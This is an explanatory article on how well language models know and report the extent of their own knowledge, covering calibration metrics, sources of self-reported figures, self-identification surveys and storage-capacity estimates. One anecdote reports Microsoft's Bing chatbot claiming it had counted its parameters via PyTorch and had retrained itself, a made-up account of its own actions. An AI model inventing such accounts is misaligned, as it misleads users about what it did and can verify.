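# How well language models judge and state the extent of their own knowledge

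## What it means to ask a language model how much it knows

People who use AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer typed questions in ordinary language, sometimes ask them about themselves. A user types "How much do you know?" and the assistant replies, say, that it knows about 1.2 billion facts. The figure looks like the result of a measurement. Whether it could be one depends on what the user meant, because the question has at least four meanings:

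- how much text the developer trained the model on, which is a count of words or of some similar unit;
- how much of that text the model retained, in facts or some other unit of knowledge, if such a total is well defined at all;
- what range the knowledge has: up to what date, in which languages, on which topics;
- how often the model's answers are right, which is a percentage and has a value only for some particular set of questions.

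The answer to one of these questions is little help in answering the others. Doubling a model's training text does not double the number of questions it gets right, and a model whose training text ends at an early date may still be very reliable about everything before that date. The methods for answering them also differ. A developer could look up the amount of training text in its own records, but measuring the share of questions a model gets right requires a test with an answer key.

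### How developers build an assistant

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers in two broad steps.

The first is pre-training. Software cuts a large body of text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and the model practises predicting the next one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's continuations are close to random. Training makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, repeated across millions of sentences, so that it gives likely continuations ("right", "around", "back") a higher probability than unlikely ones. Several continuations are usually plausible, so the finished model's output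 is partly random, and it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, including questions about itself.

Pre-training produces a program that continues text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in its notice on model training that the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Training on those ratings makes the model more likely to give the kind of response that reviewers rated highly. Developers also fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Post-training therefore affects how an assistant talks about its knowledge, including how readily it replies "I don't know".

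Some of what an assistant can report comes from neither step. Before a conversation begins, the operator of the service usually gives the assistant a text called the system prompt, which the user does not normally see. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) published a passage from the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Opus 5's training data ends before these events, so Anthropic described them in the prompt and added that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". A user who asks Opus 5 about the suspension can therefore get an accurate account that comes from the notice rather than from the model's parameters. Without the notice or a web search, the model would have no basis for such an account.

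### Text read and knowledge kept

Developers know how much text they used, but they publish little about it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the amount at "trillions of tokens", which includes images, audio and video as well as text. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists kinds of sources, including public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models, but gives no quantity in its description of the training data. The article *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists even the number of parameters as undisclosed for the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

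The EU's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the official template asks for its size only within broad ranges, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* gives the bands for text as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The largest amount in the middle band is ten thousand times the smallest. Some summaries are also hard to find or do not exist. By early December 2026, the Irish research group AIAL had found 80 of them, according to its register *GPAI Training Transparency*, and had listed 46 further models that in its preliminary view should have one. So when an assistant states the size of its training text, a true figure exists, but in most cases outsiders still have nothing precise to check it against.

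Even the exact figure would not measure how much the model knows. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and both OpenAI and Anthropic stress that their models do not store text as a database does. That description suits companies in dispute with copyright holders, and OpenAI itself qualifies it, conceding in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that a model on rare occasions repeats passages from its training data, and is more likely to repeat those that appear there many times. A model may therefore retain a much-quoted speech almost word for word, yet be unable to answer any question about a detail that appeared on a single web page.

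*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 580 tokens per parameter. If a token averages four characters and a parameter takes up two bytes, both common rules of thumb, then training compressed about 16 trillion characters of text into a file of about 14 gigabytes, more than a thousand times smaller. The paper also describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. If knowledge were measured by the number of training tokens, the two models would know the same amount, although the smaller one has less than a fifth as many parameters to store it in.

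To test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, researchers need one set of questions it can answer and another it can't. A common shortcut is to count whatever Wikipedia covers as known, because Wikipedia is usually part of the training text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, object that what a model learns often differs from what is in its training text, so some questions counted as known are unknown to the model being tested. The alternative they describe is to ask the model each question several times and count it as known if the share of right answers passes some threshold. This is better, but the amount counted as known then depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. It also depends on the wording of the prompt, since small changes can lower performance substantially, and a model may hold a fact in its parameters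 and still fail to produce it when asked.

The range of a model's knowledge is easier to outline than the amount. Developers commonly state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training material contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5, and the system card for Fable 5.1 gives June 2026. A cutoff does not show how much material covers the months before it. Knowledge of languages has no comparable boundary. Anthropic notes in the same system card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, which a list of supported languages would not show.

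### How often the answers are right

That leaves accuracy, the share of answers that are right. An overall percentage helps a developer compare two models, but it is less useful to a user who wants to know how far to trust one particular answer. For that, a model can write a probability, called its stated confidence, next to each answer. Researchers can then compare these probabilities with the results, looking for two properties.

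Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. Of all the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are right. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) puts the condition formally, let C be the confidence and let Z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is perfect if

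P(Z = 1 | C) = C

at every level of confidence that the model uses.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

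A model can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) warns that even a perfectly calibrated model can completely fail to separate right from wrong. A model that gets 66 out of 100 questions right and attaches 66% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A model that attached 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would discriminate perfectly but would be very badly calibrated unless nearly all its answers were right.

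Two scores turn up throughout the research on this subject. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, and acc(b) and conf(b) the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does without bins. It takes the difference between each answer's confidence c and its outcome y (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages over all the answers:

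Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower is better for both. ECE measures calibration alone, whereas the Brier score also penalises poor discrimination, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) points out.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
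| 90% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% | none |

Average confidence is (60 × 0.90 + 40 × 0.60) / 100 = (54 + 24) / 100 = 0.78, or 78%.

Accuracy is (42 + 24) / 100 = 0.66, or 66%.

The first bin holds 60% of the answers and has a gap of 0.20. The second holds the other 40% and has no gap, so the ECE is 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.12.

For the Brier score there are four kinds of answer to add up:

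- 42 right answers at 90%: 42 × (0.90 − 1)² = 42 × 0.01 = 0.42
- 18 wrong answers at 90%: 18 × (0.90 − 0)² = 18 × 0.81 = 14.58
- 24 right answers at 60%: 24 × (0.60 − 1)² = 24 × 0.16 = 3.84
- 16 wrong answers at 60%: 16 × (0.60 − 0)² = 16 × 0.36 = 5.76

The sum is 24.60, and dividing by 100 gives 0.246. More than half of the sum comes from the 18 wrong answers given with 90% confidence, because squaring penalizes confident errors heavily.

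A score of 0.246 means little on its own. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends comparing such a score with that of a forecaster who states the overall accuracy every time. Here that forecaster would say 66% for all 100 answers and score 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. Lower scores are better, so the model's confidence figures, taken at face value, are worse than giving every answer the same figure.

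Part of the fault is poor calibration, which is easy to fix. If the model had said 70% wherever it said 90%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would be 0.222, slightly better than the lazy forecaster's. Recalibration can't improve the score further because discrimination is weak. The AUROC is about 0.55 both before and after the fix, since relabelling the groups does not change which answers are in them. A user who acted only on the more confident answers would be right 70% of the time instead of 66%.

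ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model had said 50% for the first group, where it was right 70% of the time, the gap would still be 20 points and the ECE still 0.12, but the model would be underconfident on that group. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. In the original example that is 78 − 66 = 12 points, and positive values are common among language models. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 36 of the original example's 40 answers at 60% confidence had been right, average confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, so a single bin for all the answers would give an ECE of zero, while separate bins for the two groups would give 0.24.

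### Scores and ranges

When a question has a numerical answer, a model can express its doubt as a range, such as "the population of the town is between 40,000 and 55,000, with 90% confidence". The matching test is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. Ranges at 90% confidence should contain it about nine times in ten. Coverage alone is easy to satisfy, since a range from zero to a trillion will contain almost any population, so Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, also score ranges for sharpness, meaning how narrow they are.

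People use "overconfidence" for both overestimating one's results and giving ranges that are too narrow, but these are different faults. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes the two in human subjects. A student who believes she got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, but got three, overestimates her score. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, whatever the belief is, and it can occur with pessimism. In one of the paper's illustrations, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored above five. The students were too sure as a group, and those 20 were too sure that they had done badly.

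We cannot tell these faults apart by looking at confidence in single answers. Someone who is too sure of having picked the right option is both overrating that answer and too certain of a belief, and no further fact about the answer would show which fault explains the excess confidence. Moore and Healy instead ask about the whole set of questions. After the model in the example had given its 100 answers, we could ask it how many it got right. If it replied "78, and with 90% confidence between 76 and 80", it would overestimate its score by 12, and its range would miss the true score of 66. If it replied "78, and with 90% confidence between 60 and 96", it would overestimate by the same amount, but its range would contain the true score.

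## Where an assistant's figures about itself come from

An assistant that says it has 175 billion parameters or knows 1.2 billion facts may have taken the number from training text about earlier models, examples the developer wrote for assistant training, the system prompt, or a web search, or it may have estimated the number on the spot. The wording of the answer rarely shows which, because all five can lead to the same confident sentence. These sources differ in which figures they can supply and in the errors they produce.

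### Training text about earlier models

Pre-training data includes many papers, news articles and forum posts about language models, so a model can learn a lot about its predecessors. Willison (2023), in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, noted that ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3, an OpenAI model that people had written about before ChatGPT's training data ended. ChatGPT's answers about the newest model had no such basis because, Willison argued, training text is written before the model is trained and so cannot describe it.

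Willison was writing about Bard, a chatbot that Google had just released. A user had asked where Bard's dataset came from, and the reply listed Google's internal data, including data from Gmail. This caused alarm, and Google denied the claim. Willison argued that once a model has produced the words "Google's internal data", the names of well-known Google products are a likely continuation, whether or not the resulting claim is true.

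The argument applies more strictly to some figures than to others. Developers choose the number of parameters before training starts, so they could in principle state it in the training text. They cannot include the finished model's accuracy, because nobody knows it yet.

In practice, a model that describes itself wrongly typically describes itself as a different model. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, put questions such as "Who are you?" to 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also collected earlier reports, including one of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 when a programmer queried it directly. They first suspected that some of these models were copies of the ones they named, but the models' outputs were too different, so they concluded that the claims were hallucinations.

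*Who do LLMs self-identify as*, a 2026 survey of 190 models, asked each model eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, with no system prompt. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once. The median model did so in under 1% of its answers, or at most three out of 320, but the rate over all models was about 8% because a few gave wrong names constantly. When Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave a wrong name, it was nearly always Claude. One possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation would not easily explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, once called itself ChatGPT and another time DeepSeek. Chinese text about chatbots often concerns DeepSeek, which may be enough of an explanation.

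### GPT-3's figures as an example

A model that wrongly identifies itself as another may also repeat the other model's figures. GPT-3 is a likely source, because OpenAI published far more about it than about its successors. The figures below come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), except for the 499 billion, which is the total for the five datasets listed there.

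| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 175 billion | parameters of GPT-3, the largest of eight models in the paper |
| 45 terabytes | compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before filtering |
| 570 gigabytes | the Common Crawl text that remained after filtering |
| 499 billion tokens | all five datasets: filtered Common Crawl, a second web collection, two collections of books, and Wikipedia |
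| 300 billion tokens | the text that GPT-3 processed in training |

The last two figures differ because training did not use every dataset equally. It used Wikipedia 3.4 times on average, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. The two sizes in bytes, which people often quote as the size of GPT-3's training data, leave out the other four datasets.

Suppose a later model's training text contains thousands of pages with these figures for GPT-3 and almost nothing about the later model itself. If a user asks, "How much text were you trained on?", the model assigns a high probability to "570 gigabytes", because most answers to such questions in its training text give GPT-3's figures. The probability is even higher if the model has already called itself GPT-3 in the conversation.

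A user who looks up the figure will find it in OpenAI's paper and may take this as confirmation, although the paper is about a different model. The error can be large, since OpenAI now describes its training data as trillions of tokens, several times the 300 billion that GPT-3 processed.

### Examples written for assistant training

Willison's argument is about text written before the model existed. Developers can add facts later, during post-training, by fine-tuning the model on sample conversations about itself. The guide *Custom identity* explains how to do this for nanochat, a small open-source chatbot that by default knows nothing about itself. The developer writes a file of facts about the chatbot, has another language model turn them into conversations, and mixes these into the fine-tuning data. Finally, the developer chats with the fine-tuned model to check whether it answers correctly.

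A few training examples can be enough to teach a model facts about itself. One training mix that *Nile-Chat* (2025) documents has 14 examples about the model's identity and creators, each repeated ten times. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, has 240 such examples among about 940,000 prompts. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these examples taught Tülu 3 who had made it, but that the model then also credited Ai2 with other companies' models, because it had learned to answer "Ai2" to questions about who made a chatbot without distinguishing well enough between chatbots. A model taught its own parameter count in the same way could also give that figure for other models.

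A figure from the developer's training examples can be correct if the developer knew it and included it. It becomes wrong if the developer reuses the examples for the next version without updating them. The examples cannot include the finished model's test results, because the model is still changing while it trains on them. Examples that cover only the model's name and maker give it no basis for saying how many books it was trained on.

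In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, and put them to 16 models. Some models almost never gave a wrong identity, while others did so in most conversations. The rate fell sharply between successive versions of Kimi and of Alibaba's Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that this may be partly because developers strengthened the training on identity, but they have not confirmed this.

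### The system prompt

The system prompt can contain any figure the developer has, including test results, because the developer can write it after training. The notice about export controls in Claude Opus 5's prompt is an example. Willison acknowledged this possibility in 2023, quoting a leaked prompt that began "You are Assistant, a large language model trained by OpenAI".

An answer taken from the prompt is only as accurate as the prompt. The model usually can't check it independently, and the model's developer doesn't always write the prompt. A company that builds a service on someone else's model can give the assistant a new name and an invented number of parameters. Two people who use the same model through different services may therefore get different answers about what it is.

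Hidden prompts are also a problem for researchers, because a correct answer may come from the prompt rather than from what the model learned. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 survey of 102 models, excluded 25 others because every available provider added hidden text. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* screened for hidden text by sending single-token prompts such as "hi" and checking the provider's token count. If the count was above about ten, the provider had probably added text.

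### Web search

A page published after training can describe the finished model, so an assistant that searches the web can find information about itself that is newer than its training text. Willison explained that software runs the search and adds the results to the conversation without showing them to the user, and the model uses them to write its reply. Bard could already search the web when it made the claim about Gmail, and Google had published a paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard, that listed the kinds of text in LaMDA's training data. Willison concluded that Bard either did not search or summarised what it found in a misleading way.

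Search results can also be wrong, even about a documented figure. In *What is the size of the training set for GPT-3*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of finding figures from 570 gigabytes to 45 terabytes. The user traced both numbers to the GPT-3 paper, then divided the 570 gigabytes of Common Crawl data by its 60% share of the training mix to get a total of 950 gigabytes. But 60% is the share of training examples that came from Common Crawl. Its share of the stored data is 82%, or 410 of 499 billion tokens. If the other datasets take up about as much space per token, the total is nearer 570 / 0.82, or roughly 700 gigabytes. An assistant that found the thread could easily repeat the 950-gigabyte figure.

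An older copy of *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview by the cloud-computing company Lambda, lists 499 billion tokens as the amount of text GPT-3 was trained on, but that is the size of the datasets. Lambda has since changed the figure to 300 billion. An assistant that relied on the older copy would overstate the amount by two thirds.

An assistant also has to search for the right model. If its system prompt does not name the model and it mistakes itself for GPT-3, it may copy GPT-3's figure correctly from a reliable page and still give the wrong figure for itself.

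### Estimates made on the spot

The model can produce a figure even if none of these sources supplies one. A question that begins "how many" makes a number a likely continuation, and the training data contains enough numbers in similar sentences for the model to give one of a plausible size. If the user then asks where the figure came from, the model can produce a plausible explanation in the same way.

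In one anecdote, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that its neural network contained billions of parameters. When the user asked how it knew, Bing replied that it could count them and that it had looked up the "shape" of its matrices in PyTorch, a Python library for building neural networks. When asked whether the number came from training data or from the Python query, it said both. It added that it had once believed Sydney was the capital of Australia and had retrained itself after a user corrected it.

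The method Bing described is real. A programmer who has the model's files can take the shape of each matrix, meaning its number of rows and columns, multiply the two numbers, and add up the results for all the matrices. The user did not believe that Bing could do this, and nothing in the story suggests that it had access to its own files. "Billions" may well have been true anyway. One user's account of one conversation cannot show how often chatbots invent measurements, but it does show that a detailed description of a measurement is no evidence that one took place.

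Newer models sometimes give a more sober answer. *Some models don't identify with their official name* records how Kimi K2.5 replied when the person who ran the March 2026 survey suggested that it was not Claude. In one run it said that it could not inspect its own code or weights (another word for parameters), and in another it said that it would be sceptical. The first reply is better, but a user cannot count on getting it.

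An estimate can be sound if its inputs are. If an assistant's parameter count is in its system prompt, the assistant can multiply that number by two bytes per parameter to get the approximate size of its files. If an operator ran an open model on a computer where the model could execute code and read its own files, the model could carry out the count that Bing described. The user could then ask to see the program and its output.

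### Why there is no tally to read off

A language model has to guess at such things, even though it was trained on all the text, because it has no separate entries that software could count the way it can count records in a database. Training leaves only small changes to the model's parameters, and the same parameters contribute to answers on many unrelated subjects.

The software that runs the training counts tokens and records the total in the developer's logs. Training does not store this total in the model's parameters in a form the model could report. The developer can supply it later through fine-tuning or the system prompt, as with any other fact from outside the model.

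Books would be even harder to count. GPT-3's training went through one of its two book collections almost twice and through less than half of the other, so someone would first have to decide whether to count a book that the model processed only in part. The parameters contain no list of titles. When a user asks for the number, the model predicts the next tokens, and as Willison pointed out, it has no separate mechanism for questions about itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect* (2025) found no sign that the 21 open models it tested had privileged access to their own linguistic knowledge.

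On a narrow topic, a model's answers can still reflect how much it knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to list everything they knew about particular topics, and checked whether they recalled too much, too little or the right amount. Every kind of model they tested could recall the right amount once it was large enough. But a model that stops at the right point in a list has recalled the items rather than looked up a total. The researchers had also decided beforehand what each list should contain, and nobody has a comparable list of everything a model knows.

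### Tests of what models know about themselves

The best-known attempt to test such self-knowledge broadly is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) describes it as having seven categories of question-answering and instruction-following tasks. Some questions cover facts about the model, such as its training data and the setting it is running in. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), other tasks require the model to recognise text it has written or to follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is.

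*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, and so may partly measure general ability. One would expect this correlation if models answer some of the questions from training text. A model that has learned a lot about language models can often be right about itself by describing a typical one. It can work out this way that it has no body, but not how many parameters it has.

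A newer test, *AwarenessBench* (2026), avoids part of this difficulty by comparing what a model says about itself with what it does. Its 14,381 items cover 15 abilities, including recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the same question and has to say, yes or no, whether it can answer correctly. The conversations are separate because a model that could see its first answer might judge that answer instead of its knowledge. The best of the 18 models tested did better than the human average over the whole benchmark, but most fell well short of people in the part on self-awareness.

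This is a fairer test of self-knowledge than a question about parameters, which a model can answer correctly only if somebody has told it the answer or it can look it up. The test works because each item has an answer key, but it can't be used to check a claim to know 1.2 billion facts.

### Documented, undisclosed and ill-defined figures

Whether anyone can check a figure depends more on what it measures than on the assistant. Some figures are documented, some exist but are undisclosed, and some have no single right answer until the question is more precise.

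| Kind of figure | Example | Is there a true value? | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | parameters of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b | yes | yes, in published sources or the model's files |
| Undisclosed | parameters of Claude Fable 5 | yes | no, although outsiders can make estimates |
| Ill-defined | number of facts a model knows | only once someone has defined a fact and a test for knowing it | no |

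Even a documented figure can need explaining. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists gpt-oss-20b with 21 billion parameters, of which the model uses 3.6 billion for any one token. An assistant running on this model could reasonably say that it has 21 billion parameters, or 20 billion based on its name. An answer of 3.6 billion would also be defensible if the assistant explained that this is the number used for each token.

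*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed sizes of closed models from how well they answer factual questions, because a larger model can store more facts. Among Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose names state their size, accuracy rises from 34% at 9 billion parameters to 45% at 30 billion, 55% at 70 billion and 61% at 120 billion. But the relation is loose. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 17%, and a later one with 0.8 billion scored 14%. Such an estimate is still better founded than the assistant's own statement, unless the developer has given the assistant the number. If the assistant is guessing, nobody outside the company can tell whether the guess is right.

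Anthropic could publish the number of parameters in Claude Fable 5, but it could not settle the claim to know 1.2 billion facts the same way, because it has no count of facts. To make one, it would first have to decide, for example, whether "Paris is the capital of France" and "France's capital is Paris" are one fact or two, and whether a model knows a fact that it gets right only half the time.

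## Whether the amount a model knows can be counted

Nobody can count a model's facts directly, but researchers have measured three related quantities: how much information its parameters can store, how many statements it writes when asked for everything it knows, and how well it does on a test whose questions range from easy to very obscure. Other people can repeat these measurements, which they can't do with an assistant's own claim about how much it knows. Converting the results into a number of facts takes further assumptions, though, and the number can vary several-fold depending on those assumptions.

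### Storage capacity

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of an institution's founding year. If about 500 different years are plausible, picking the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need training data with a known number of bits. They also have to rule out that the model worked out its answers rather than recalled them. Ordinary text makes both difficult. For example, a model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have memorised or calculated it.

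Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoided this difficulty in 2024 by using artificial facts. If software invents a person and picks a birth year at random, a model can't work out the year by reasoning, so a model that reliably gives it must have stored it. The number of years the software could have picked determines how many bits the fact contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that models store about 2 bits per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues note that this estimate relied on quantization, the rounding of a model's parameters so that each takes up less space. If a model still gives the facts after the rounding, it did not need the lost space to store them.

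Morris and colleagues' own experiment used text without any meaning. They trained small models of the GPT-2 design on strings of 64 tokens, and software drew each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. One token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and one string 64 × 11 = 704 bits, so a dataset of N strings contains

H = 704 × N bits.

After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the dataset with the model's help. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If the model has learned a string by heart, p is close to 1 for each token and the string costs almost nothing. If it has learned nothing about the string, the cost is the full 704 bits. The amount memorised is the difference:

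memorised bits = H − bits still needed with the model's help

The models memorised small datasets completely. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose to a ceiling and stayed there. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings.

The main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter, but individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These models stored each parameter in 16 bits, so the recoverable information amounted to less than a quarter of the available space. Doubling the storage to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

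The largest model in this experiment had about 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is 50,000 times larger. Some indirect evidence supports applying the result to larger models. Morris and colleagues used their capacity figure to predict how well one could tell whether a text had been in a model's training data, and tested the predictions on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Four of the six predictions came within about 3 points of the observed score on a scale from 0 to 100, and the worst missed by 9.

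When a dataset of real text exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about individual passages and learned more of the patterns that passages share. On the largest datasets, models completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen. A correct completion therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the passage, and a model may also state a fact correctly without having stored it.

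### What a trillion parameters could hold

The two results give the following capacities for a model with a trillion parameters. A byte has 8 bits.

- At 2 bits per parameter: 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 / 8 = 250 billion bytes, or 250 gigabytes.
- At 3.6 bits per parameter: 1,000,000,000,000 × 3.6 / 8 = 450 billion bytes, or 450 gigabytes.

Both ceilings apply only to models that learn as the ones in the experiments did. Morris and colleagues call their result a lower bound on capacity, because ordinary training may not find the best way to use the parameters. The only absolute limit is the size of the model's file, which is 2,000 gigabytes for a trillion parameters at two bytes each.

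For models such as gpt-oss-20b, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total parameter count is the better number for this calculation. In both versions of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, the total predicted such models' scores on factual questions considerably better than the number used per token.

To get from bits to facts, one divides by the number of bits that a fact takes up:

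facts = parameters × bits per parameter / bits per fact

Nobody has measured how many bits a real fact takes to store, so any figure is an assumption. Picking one name from about a million equally likely names takes 20 bits, and picking two takes 40. For a fact that links two names, a reasonable estimate is 40 bits if the model has to store both names and 20 if it only has to store the second.

| Bits per parameter | Bits per fact | Most facts a trillion parameters could hold |
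|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 50 billion |
| 2 | 20 | 100 billion |
| 3.6 | 40 | 90 billion |
| 3.6 | 20 | 180 billion |

The highest result is 3.6 times the lowest for the same model. A different choice of fact would widen the range. If every fact were a 9-bit founding year and the names of the institutions took no bits to store, the maximum would be 400 billion facts.

A real model will fall short of these maximums, partly because it also has to store grammar, vocabulary and the ability to write programs or solve equations. Nobody knows what share of the parameters that takes. A model also needs to see a fact repeatedly to memorise it, and much of what is on the web appears there only once or twice. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata,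 the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia.

### Having the model write everything down

A more direct approach is to have a model state its knowledge and count the statements. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) start with the name of the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They ask the model to list everything it knows about Bush as triples, which are facts in the form of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The model then picks out the people, places and other named things among the objects. Each new name becomes the subject of another prompt, and the process repeats layer by layer.

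The first large run used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) reports that the run took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities (named things). It ended at the researchers' preset limit of ten layers, before the model had run out of answers.

Hu and colleagues then applied the method to the larger GPT-4.1, again for ten layers. The run took 18 days, cost about $14,000 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. The similar totals don't show that the two models know about the same amount, because both runs ended at a limit the researchers had chosen.

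Hu and colleagues also checked how many of GPT-4.1's triples were correct. In an automated comparison with web pages, 75.5% of a random sample of 1,000 were rated true, 19.5% false and 5% plausible. People who checked another 100 by hand rated 75% correct and 14% wrong. At these rates, about 75 million triples in the whole collection would be true. The rates are for GPT-4.1 only, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini may not have been as accurate.

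Even 75 million is not a count of separate facts, because the model used different words for the same thing. The collection originally had 936,000 kinds of relation, and merging those with similar names left 381,000. It lists over a million entities as "person" and another 139,000 as "human". The more such terms are merged, the lower the count of facts. Some marriages also count twice, with one triple under each spouse, though GPT-4.1 listed most marriages under only one spouse.

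### Whether the answers run out

If a model's knowledge is finite, this kind of questioning should eventually stop producing new names. Continuing a full run until that happens is too expensive, so Giordano and Razniewski restricted the questions to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the American sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German company shares. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each topic under identical conditions. All 30 runs ended on their own within a few hours.

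Not all of the other models stopped, and the researchers ended unfinished runs after 96 hours. The table gives the results for Babylon, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Runs that ended | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
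| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |

Llama 4 Scout produced over 200 times as many triples about Babylon as GPT-4.1-mini, but most of the surplus was invented, so the difference in triples does not measure a difference in knowledge. Llama 4 Scout made up Wikidata identification numbers and moved off topic to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken endlessly repeated a syllable in the name of a Babylonian king, and each repetition counted as a new entity.

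Even with GPT-4.1-mini, whether a run finished depended on the language of the prompt. Runs in English and six other languages finished, but those in Italian, German and French kept producing slight variations on names the model had already given. In Italian, for example, the model went from the government of Elam, a neighbouring kingdom, to the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. So when a run ends, the model has stopped naming new things in response to that prompt, but it may still have knowledge that the prompt didn't draw out.

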